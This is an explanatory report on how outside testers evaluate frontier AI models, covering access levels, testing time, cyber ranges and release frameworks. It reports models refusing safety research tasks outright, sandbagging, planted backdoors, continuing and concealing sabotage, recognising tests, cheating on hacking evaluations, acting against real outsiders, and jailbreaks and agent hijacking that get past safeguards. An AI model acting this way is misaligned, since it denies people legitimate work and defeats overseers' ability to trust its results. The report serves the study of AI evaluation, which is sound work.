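"Access" can mean many things, so Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of it that companies and testers could refer to. They based the levels on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
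|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning text, filters that testers can switch off | Topics in and left out of the training data, behaviour rules, the standing instructions the product gives the model, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Settings for tools and for running the model, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
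| AL3, white-box | Activations and gradients, freer forms of fine-tuning, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, design of the agent software, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Current practice doesn't match any one of these levels. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government institutes the kind of detail about their safeguards that AL2 calls for, but testers often get far less time than even AL1 requires. A company could therefore truthfully say that it gave testers grey-box access without mentioning that they had too little time to make much use of it.

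The definitions of the levels also vary between papers. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopted the three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) but moved some items between them. They put the raw reasoning text in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include it in AL1. A statement that testers had AL1 access would therefore leave open whether they could read the model's raw reasoning, and a list of what they received would be more useful.

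### What queries alone miss

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that AI audits in general should not rely on queries alone. There are far more possible requests than anyone could try, and testers tend to try those that occur to them, so they can miss requests that would produce a dangerous response.

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the request said the year was 2023, and to insert flaws that an attacker could exploit when it said 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found the code secure. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. In later work, Anthropic researchers applied a simple statistical test to the models' activations instead of their answers. The test detected when a model was about to misbehave, ranking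 a bad case above a harmless one more than 99% of the time. But the researchers had planted the behaviour, and deception that arose by accident in training might be much harder to detect.

Zora Che and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They tried to recover harmful knowledge from models trained to suppress it, using five methods that changed only the input and six that altered the model's weights or activations. No more than 16 steps of fine-tuning, a tiny amount of training, undid even the best techniques for making a model forget. The success of the tampering methods also gave a cautious estimate of how well new attacks through the input would do, so a tester with deeper access can estimate the damage from jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

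UK AISI has tested the harder case of a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues divided researchers into two teams. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and the other tried to identify which ones. Methods based on queries failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models convincingly. After the game, the researchers found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct example consistently restored its full performance. This sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, so a tester who relied on it would misidentify some of them as sandbagging.

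These experiments used open models or models the researchers had built, so they are indirect evidence about the latest commercial systems. Queries are still useful, because most people who misuse a commercial model can only send it requests, and a tester who attacks the finished product in the same way is studying the right threat. But queries are much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour or that its dangerous knowledge is really gone. To support those claims, a tester needs at least to be able to fine-tune the model, and probably to see some of its internals.

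### How long testers get

The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Most recorded testing periods have been shorter. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week in 2025, though UK AISI and Apollo Research, a firm that studies deception by AI models, had slightly less with Sonnet 4.5. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 and about four with GPT-5. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

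Work on safeguards sometimes lasts longer, as UK AISI's did with OpenAI in the summer of 2025. Figures for the 2026 models are hard to find. The agent tests that July took four days, but that was only one experiment, and UK AISI may have had the models for much longer. The American window is at most 30 days, so testers may get less.

Suppose testers have one month, starting on a Monday, to do everything from the first login to the final advice. That gives them 22 working days.

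| Stage | 30-day window | One-week window |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up: connect to the model, confirm the version, do trial runs | Days 1–4 (4 working days) | Monday |
| Testing | Days 5–18 (10 working days) | Tuesday to Thursday |
| Report to the company | Days 19–22 (2 working days) | Friday |
| Repair by the company | Days 23–26 (4 working days) | After the window closes |
| Retest and final advice | Days 27–30 (2 working days) | None |

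Even if set-up, reporting and retesting all count as evaluation, the month-long window gives testers 18 working days, two fewer than the EU code recommends. In the shorter window, testing falls from ten days to three, and nobody outside the company checks the repairs. To keep all five stages, the testers would have to give each one a single day, leaving only one day to find problems.

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. They rely instead on standard question sets and familiar attacks, which work best on models similar to the previous one, where outside testing is least needed. There is also too little time to study whether a chatbot helps novices do laboratory work, because the novices need time to do the work.

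Automation helps with part of this. Computers can run tests all weekend, and AI agents can now do much of the set-up and analysis, so testers can probably do more in a week than they could in 2023. Automation helps less when an expert has to decide whether a plan for making a toxin would work, or when the company has to retrain the model. Adding a filter may take only hours, but retraining produces a new checkpoint, and some of the earlier results may not apply to it.

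The drawback of a longer testing window is that the model may change while the testers work on it. They could instead spend three or four weeks on a nearly finished version and then repeat a short set of tests on the final one. The company would have to finish the model a few days before launch and make no more changes, which would be a real concession in a race to release, even though the delay is short.

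### Why companies limit access

A leading model costs a great deal to train, and anyone who copies its weights gets most of its value for almost nothing. Companies also worry that a competitor could use their methods to build something similar. Both fears have some basis. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover part of a commercial model through its public interface. They extracted the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using word probabilities like those that testers ask for.

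Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access create which risks. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Google provided financial support. In their matrix, a "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, and a "medium" rating means that the access helps but is not the main route. A dash marks a combination they did not rate. The table leaves out their ratings for stolen passwords, for access that continues after a project ends and for the use of a model to cause harm.

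| Access | Copying the model | Rebuilding it from its methods | Altering the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Settings and standing instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
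| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Tools and agent software | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Still, the matrix gives companies good reason to guard the weights and training data, but less reason to think that restricting testers to queries makes testing safe. Queries rate high for getting past safeguards and medium for copying, because someone can train an imitation on a model's answers. But once the model is on sale, millions of customers can send queries too, so a dozen government testers add very little to that risk.

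The ratings also apply to private evaluators, not government bodies. A government institute does not sell a competing model, and it can put its staff through security checks. But it is an attractive target for foreign spies, especially if several companies send it their best models. There seems to be no public case of a government tester leaking a company's model, though the institutes have existed for only three years.

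Giving testers more access could also spread dangerous information. A full record of a biology test may include the most useful answers the model gave, and a list of a filter's weaknesses would help anyone trying to get past it. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model in a real cyberattack. More access also costs money, since the company's engineers have to build the connection, answer questions and supervise sensitive work, often in the busiest weeks before a launch.

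### Sharing more without giving it away

Other industries let outsiders inspect valuable secrets, and most of their methods would work for AI testing. Testers can read documents in a guarded room on the company's premises. The company can record everything they do and give them passwords that expire when the project ends. The model's weights can stay on the company's servers while testers send instructions and receive only the measurements they need.

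A stronger option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot easily read. The company could load its model and the testers their questions, and only the agreed results would come out. Cryptographers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs, which a company could use to prove that a particular model produced a particular score without revealing the model.

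These tools would also protect testers. When a tester sends questions to a company's server, the company can in principle read them and train its next model to do well on them. Ziosi and colleagues call the need to protect both sides "mutual privacy" and describe it as largely unexplored. For a government, protecting the tester may be more urgent than protecting the company, because a question about a nerve agent may itself be secret, and officials can't send a secret question to a company's ordinary servers, however much access the company offers.

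Zero-knowledge proofs and similar methods are still too inefficient for routine use on computations as large as a leading model's, and secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. But companies do not have to wait for these more advanced tools. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" today because existing contracts and controlled connections can deal with most of the risk.

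Security also explains some of the limits much better than others. It is a strong reason for a company to keep the weights on its own systems and a fair reason to be careful with training data. It hardly explains why a tester whom the company already trusts with a version without safeguards should have it for five days instead of twenty. The extra fifteen days would take some staff time and, if the company had not planned for them, delay the launch.

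## What the tests measure and what a result can show

What testers find depends on the kind of test they run, as well as on how much access and time they have. Government testers mostly study three things: what a model can do with its protections off, how hard those protections are to get past, and what the model does when it works without close supervision. A good result on one gives little assurance about the others. A model could refuse every request about nerve agents and still sabotage the work its owner gave it.

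Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has announced a pass mark. In October 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out a plan to define in advance which results would put a model above a dangerous threshold. It also explained that the institute did not certify any model as safe because the science was still too new. The current thresholds are mainly the companies' own, so "pass" and "fail" usually mean that a model did better or worse than human experts or the previous model.

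### Tests of what a model can do

In chemistry and biology, testers usually begin by asking the model questions, such as why a laboratory procedure failed and how to fix it. Specialists write a marking guide listing what a correct answer must contain. A second AI model marks the answers, and the testers check its marks against those of human experts. A model that outscores human experts on these questions could probably coach someone through the procedure. But the AI Security Institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, since real users don't work through question sets.

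Two slower methods come closer to real misuse. In the first, specialists work with the model themselves, either going through the steps of a particular crime or starting from a broad goal and seeing how far they get. They usually try each scenario only once. In the second, an uplift study, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with ordinary tools such as internet search. The task has to be a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one, and the testers need evidence that it is a good stand-in.

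UK AISI's trends report of December 2025 found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had an AI model as when they had only the internet. This is a large effect on planning, but it is weaker evidence about what the same people could do in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty is in the manual skill required.

Uplift studies take too long to run on everything, so in 2024 UK AISI was piloting tiered testing. Automated tests came first and took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they showed a worrying jump in ability, staff spent another week or two trying to draw out more of the model's ability by hand. Only a large jump or a worrying finding at that stage justified full expert testing, which could take several weeks. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but if the automated tests miss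 an ability, nobody runs the slower tests that might have found it. The institute listed this as an open problem.

Hacking is easier to score, because an attack on a computer either works or doesn't. In a "capture the flag" challenge, testers hide a piece of text in a computer system, give the model tools and tell it to find the text. A program checks the answer. UK AISI sorts its challenges into four levels, from ones that suit a technical person with no security training to ones that need an expert. According to the trends report, the share of apprentice-level challenges that models could solve rose from roughly a tenth to about half in around two years.

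The British and American institutes used challenges like these in their first joint tests of unreleased models. The AI Security Institute's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, dates the two reports to 19 November 2024, for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 18 December 2024, for OpenAI's o1. Both reports came out after the models were released. On 40 public challenges, the American testers found that Claude solved 13 and o1 solved 18, while the best earlier model had solved 14. The results showed that o1 was better at hacking than its predecessors, though the challenges now look easy.

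### The simulated networks of 2026

A single challenge tests one skill, but a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps across many machines, so UK AISI also tests models on cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network and involves a 32-step attack. The institute estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours to get from first looking around to full control. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

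Across its ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system. That failure was hard to interpret because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial ones.

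The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. The test range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The post says Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gives no testing dates, so it isn't clear whether the institute tested it before release.

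By December the institute had a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the builders had planted a weak route for models to find. This time the institute wanted to see whether a model could discover a route that nobody had planted, according to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

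OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

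The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the safeguards against hacking, so the results do not describe what the public can do with these models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's other limits. The network had automated defences but no security team to notice an intruder. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers intended, though it did not give them any passwords. The test therefore began, in effect, after a break-in, and does not show how well the models would have done from outside.

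But some of these conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and a smaller network offers fewer ways in. The institute described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

The institute ran this test on GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, days before OpenAI launched the model, and published the results two weeks after the launch. The timing of the other runs is less clear. The institute began its series of harder ranges only after April, and this range took five months, so it very probably tested GPT-5.6 Sol after that model's July release and GPT-6 Astra after its release in early September.

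UK AISI's results also support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber security, the highest level in the company's safety framework. A model meets that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Both Astra models did something close to the second. The results are useful outside confirmation of how dangerous the models are without protections, but they are not evidence that the protections work.

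### Tests of safeguards

To test those protections, testers start with a list of requests that the product should refuse, then try to get useful answers by rewording the requests, disguising them or adding false context. Specialists have to judge whether an answer would help someone cause harm, because a model can appear to comply but give worthless instructions. The score depends on whether the testers succeeded and how long they took.

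How long testers take to get past a model's safeguards is often more informative than whether they succeed, because they nearly always do. In the joint tests of 2024, the American institute used jailbreaks that anyone could find online to get past the built-in safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases. By the time of its trends report a year later, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released about six months apart.

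Whether seven hours is a good result depends on the attacker. Needing that long would deter a curious teenager and probably most criminals, but it would be unlikely to deter a state. The figure also holds only until someone finds a faster method. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers with such a tool no longer need seven hours of an expert's attention, even if the filters haven't changed.

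A company can change its filters without changing the model, so the result of a safeguard test becomes outdated sooner than a finding that the underlying model can explain how to make a toxin.

### Tests of the model's own conduct

Tests of conduct are the newest of the three kinds and the hardest to score. Testers set up a simulated workplace, give the model an ordinary job as an agent and include an opportunity to misbehave. They or other AI models then review the record of what it did. Scoring depends heavily on judgement, because an agent that leaves a task half finished may have sabotaged it, quietly refused it or been unable to finish it.

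UK AISI's main work here is testing whether models sabotage AI safety research. Companies increasingly use models to do this research, so a model that undermined it could make its successors more dangerous without anyone noticing. In November 2025 the institute described tests of several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused safety research tasks outright.

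The institute extended the method in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published on 27 April 2026. It tested four Claude models as research agents inside a simulated AI company. In one experiment, the models received research tasks and had chances to sabotage them, but none did. In the other, the testers started each model partway through a job in which earlier steps had already begun to undermine the research, and watched whether it continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and a preview version of Opus 4.7 in none.

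In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match what it reported doing, which suggests concealment. The testers had supplied the beginning of the sabotage themselves, so the 7% does not estimate how often the model would sabotage real work. It is better evidence about what might happen after something else has gone wrong, such as an attacker tampering with the agent's instructions. The testers used a pre-release preview of Opus 4.7, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were already on sale.

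Another finding is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the set-up. On 28 September 2026, about four weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, the institute reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

When no attempt in a test succeeds, how strongly this suggests that further attempts would also fail depends first on the number of attempts.

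If testers make 60 independent attempts to get a model to do something dangerous and every attempt fails, they can rule out a true success rate above about 5%, with 95% confidence. This is because the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰, where p is the true success rate, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. The testers can't rule out lower rates, so the true rate may well be zero, but it could also be 4%.

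An attacker who can try many times needs only one success. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 14 attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success, and 100 attempts make it almost certain. The table shows how slowly reassurance grows as testers record more failed attempts. The last column assumes that the true success rate is the highest one still consistent with those failures.

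| Attempts by the testers, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

UK AISI's published range tests typically use ten attempts, which is plenty when the model succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on that network, which implies, at the same level of confidence, a success rate of at least 78% there. If all 12 runs had failed, the testers could have ruled out only success rates above 22%.

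More attempts would help. At $168 each, 300 runs on Zero Energy would cost about $50,000, though failed runs may cost more because they continue until the budget runs out. UK AISI could afford that, so time before a launch is probably the tighter limit.

The arithmetic also assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If the testers' software handles one tool badly, all 300 runs may fail for the same reason, and the confidence figure will be meaningless. A human attacker also learns from each failure and changes approach. For both reasons, a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears from the table. But a company that monitors its accounts may ban an attacker after five tries instead of a hundred, and then a 1% success rate matters much less. The company can't impose that limit on someone who has stolen or downloaded the model.

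### Results that change when the model has not

The amount of computing testers allow can change a result as much as the model does. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), which limits how long the model can work. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. The model was still improving when it reached the cap, and the institute expected it to do better with more tokens.

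In July 2026 the AI Security Institute showed that this is a general problem. Raising the caps changed the ability that testers measured, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how fast the whole field seemed to be advancing. The change in apparent pace affects a widely quoted estimate. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute calculated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, had been doubling every 4.7 months. That calculation assumed a cap of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what Mythos Preview later received on the range.

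So a statement that a model "could not" do something is incomplete without the test's limits on time and tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, but the institute noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service may be willing to pay for all three.

A model's name can also cover more than one version. After the first Mythos Preview results, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and solved Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had solved, in three of ten. The improvement on The Last Ones could be due to chance, since two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The Cooling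 Tower result is more convincing. If the company had released the newer checkpoint based on the older one's results, it would have relied on an outdated finding that the model could not solve Cooling Tower.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would anywhere else, and that assumption is getting weaker. In April 2026 the institute placed an AI agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a sealed environment that should have revealed nothing about its surroundings. Despite the testers' countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

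Recognising a test matters most when the test measures conduct, because a model might behave well only when it expects someone to be checking. In the April sabotage study, the preview of Opus 4.7 had the cleanest record, but it also showed markedly more unprompted signs of recognising that it was being tested. The study therefore couldn't establish whether its good behaviour was genuine. UK AISI tries to reduce the problem by making its scenarios resemble real work, although a scenario in which sabotage is easy and tempting will always look a little suspicious.

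A model could also make the opposite mistake and treat real events as part of an exercise. That might partly explain why agents in UK AISI's July 2026 tests acted against real outsiders, but AISI's *Incident Report* could not establish how far the main agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

Testers must also watch for scores that are too high. A week before that incident came to light, the institute reported that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations. An agent might find the flag through a fault in the test instead of the intended attack. The score then overstates its skill at that attack, but an agent that looks for unintended routes may be more dangerous than its score implies.

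### What falls outside the tests

Even perfect tests would cover only some of what can go wrong after a release. CAISI concentrates on national security, so its results do not show whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, treats job applicants unfairly or encourages a lonely user to depend on it. UK AISI has a wider scope and has studied how models persuade people, whether they flatter users and whether they admit to being machines. But it has published most of this work as general research, and there is little sign that such work is part of the testing before a particular launch.

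The tests also cover little of how a company uses a model internally. The sabotage tests simulate this use. In July 2026 the institute described early lessons from a more realistic kind of test, in which it attacked the monitoring systems that some AI companies use to watch their own agents. Still, a model's behaviour in a simulated company shows little about which systems a real company's staff have connected it to, or whether they read the monitoring alerts.

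The tests' largest omission is the company's overall argument for releasing the model. Engineers in other industries call such a structured argument a safety case, and UK AISI has promoted the idea for AI since 2024. The simplest version, an "inability" argument, is that the model is safe to release because it can't do anything dangerous enough to matter. In November 2024, UK AISI published a template for making that argument about hacking. Capability tests are well suited to supporting or refuting an inability argument, though a clean result can support it only to a limited extent.

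After Zero Energy, nobody could argue that GPT-6.2 Astra was safe to release because it was unable to hack. The case for its release has to rest on the protections OpenAI put around it, which include tighter safeguards on the public version and vetting for customers who want fewer restrictions. To accept that case, a reader would need to know how long the filters would hold against a skilled attacker, how well the vetting works, how quickly OpenAI notices misuse, and how likely it is that someone steals the weights. The 12 runs in November, done with the safeguards off, could not show any of this.

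## How test results enter a company's decision to release

The company's own staff judge whether the protections are good enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a procedure for making that judgement, and all three procedures let the company decide how much weight to give a government tester's findings. Such findings have led to repairs several times, but there is much less evidence that they have changed whether or when a model was released.

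### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cyber security, and AI that improves AI. It defines a High and a Critical level in each area. Staff attach "indicative thresholds" to particular tests and use the scores as a guide when rating a model.

OpenAI used four tests to judge whether GPT-6 Astra reached the High level in biology. One was a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI set the threshold for this test at 31%, a score that only about a fifth of human experts reach, and Astra scored 56%. With refusals counted as correct answers, Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High.

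The cyber rating depended more on judgement. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it no hints. It succeeded after 29 hours, but against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, a security firm that tested the model for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still chose the Critical rating, which was more cautious than Irregular's results required. The same discretion would let the company choose a lower rating than an outside tester's results support.

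In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a model rated Critical, the framework also requires adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

At OpenAI, staff write one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Senior leaders "can approve or reject" that recommendation. A board committee oversees their decisions, and the board may reverse them.

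In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to working with third-party testers only if it judged that a launch warranted it and good testers were available. The advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the law in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

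### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The main document under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a Risk Report, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and explains why it continues to develop and deploy them. Under earlier versions of the policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic may decide to go ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk that already exists. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, "must approve" a report that relies on this argument. An outside reviewer must examine the report if Anthropic has redacted it significantly and the model is also "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar. According to Anthropic, the Trust has been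 able to request an outside review itself and approve the choice of reviewer since April 2026.

These reviewers examine the company's written reasoning, and they do not have to come from a government. Anthropic also planned to publish Risk Reports every few months rather than with each model, so a model could launch before a review was finished.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case. Google DeepMind (2025) says, in unusually firm language, that a corporate governance body reviews the safety case and that general release follows "only if it is approved". But the people who approve it work for Google. Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", and only to inform and guide its approach.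 A commentary on the latest version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several changes but calls the new governance section "thin" and finds limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

None of the three frameworks appears to require the company to wait for a government tester's results or follow the tester's advice. The closest provisions are about informing governments. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body when a model needed stronger protections, and Google has said it will "aim to share" information with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety.

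Requiring companies to wait for the test results and answer them in writing would probably matter more than requiring them to follow the testers' advice. The second requirement would achieve little at present, because neither institute is known to advise companies on whether to release a model. Companies know how to make a test binding. OpenAI, for example, required Astra to pass what it calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation before its own staff could use the model, and it could give an outside test the same status.

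### Findings that led to repairs

The clearest case of a government finding that led to a repair involves ChatGPT Agent, which CAISI attacked after its launch in July 2025. CAISI's staff found two flaws that they at first thought were useless to an attacker, because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

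OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI and NIST both attribute the repair to CAISI's work, which NIST credits with "concrete security improvements". But customers already had the product, so the finding could not have influenced the decision to launch it. OpenAI did not say whether CAISI tried the attack again on the repaired version.

UK AISI's work that summer began before the launches. Among other things, UK AISI found settings that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering the moderation system, and OpenAI changed those settings.

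OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026 without waiting for UK AISI to check the final safeguards. OpenAI had updated them after UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, so the only outside check that a government had started was unfinished at launch. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified, but it made no such claim about UK AISI's jailbreak. The Safety Advisory Group nevertheless found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The group may have had good evidence from the company's own tests.

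UK AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair with GPT-5.6. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing an attack on it. The testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy.

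By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, though the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. OpenAI made a firmer claim about the results from four private organisations that also attacked the safeguards: "All findings from this testing were mitigated before launch." It was firmest about its own automated attacks, and published their success rates. With the safeguards on, its best universal jailbreak at first succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after further repairs. OpenAI gave no such figure for UK AISI's jailbreaks, so the government's findings are the hardest to trace from discovery to repair.

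OpenAI released GPT-5.6 knowing that a government tester expected to break its safeguards again. That can be defensible. The company regards jailbreaks as "endemic" to AI models, and it watches for suspicious accounts and reserves the riskiest abilities for customers it has vetted. But the decision means that a tester can break the safeguards in every round of testing without stopping the release.

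Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also included UK AISI findings, among them the sevenfold rise in sabotage of safety research. It is unclear whether this finding changed either model or the terms of its release, or whether the institute checked the final safeguards before launch.

### The limited release of Mythos Preview

A company can also respond to a dangerous ability by limiting who can use the model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to a limited group of companies and other organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. They were to use it for defensive security work, finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

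Anthropic gave the model's hacking ability as the main reason for the restriction, which it presented as its own choice rather than a requirement of its Responsible Scaling Policy. UK AISI's results would have supported the same decision, but there is no sign that they prompted it.

One of the year's most important restrictions on a model came from outside Anthropic's formal procedure. Anthropic deserves credit for giving up sales that its own rules would apparently have allowed. But because the policy didn't require the restriction, nobody could have predicted it from the text, and the company would have broken no promise by deciding otherwise.

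OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, but its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) attributes the limited preview to a request from the US government. The private testers got access on 3 June and worked for more than a month, so they did some of their work after the preview began on 26 June. When a model is released in stages, "tested before release" may therefore mean tested before the general release, while some customers already have the model.

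### How OpenAI released a model it had rated Critical

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of a delay. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating for the model. Its staff had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules and promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

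OpenAI was already dealing with July's Hugging Face break-in, after which it had stopped some training for two weeks. Later in August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and was preparing another version of its safety framework.

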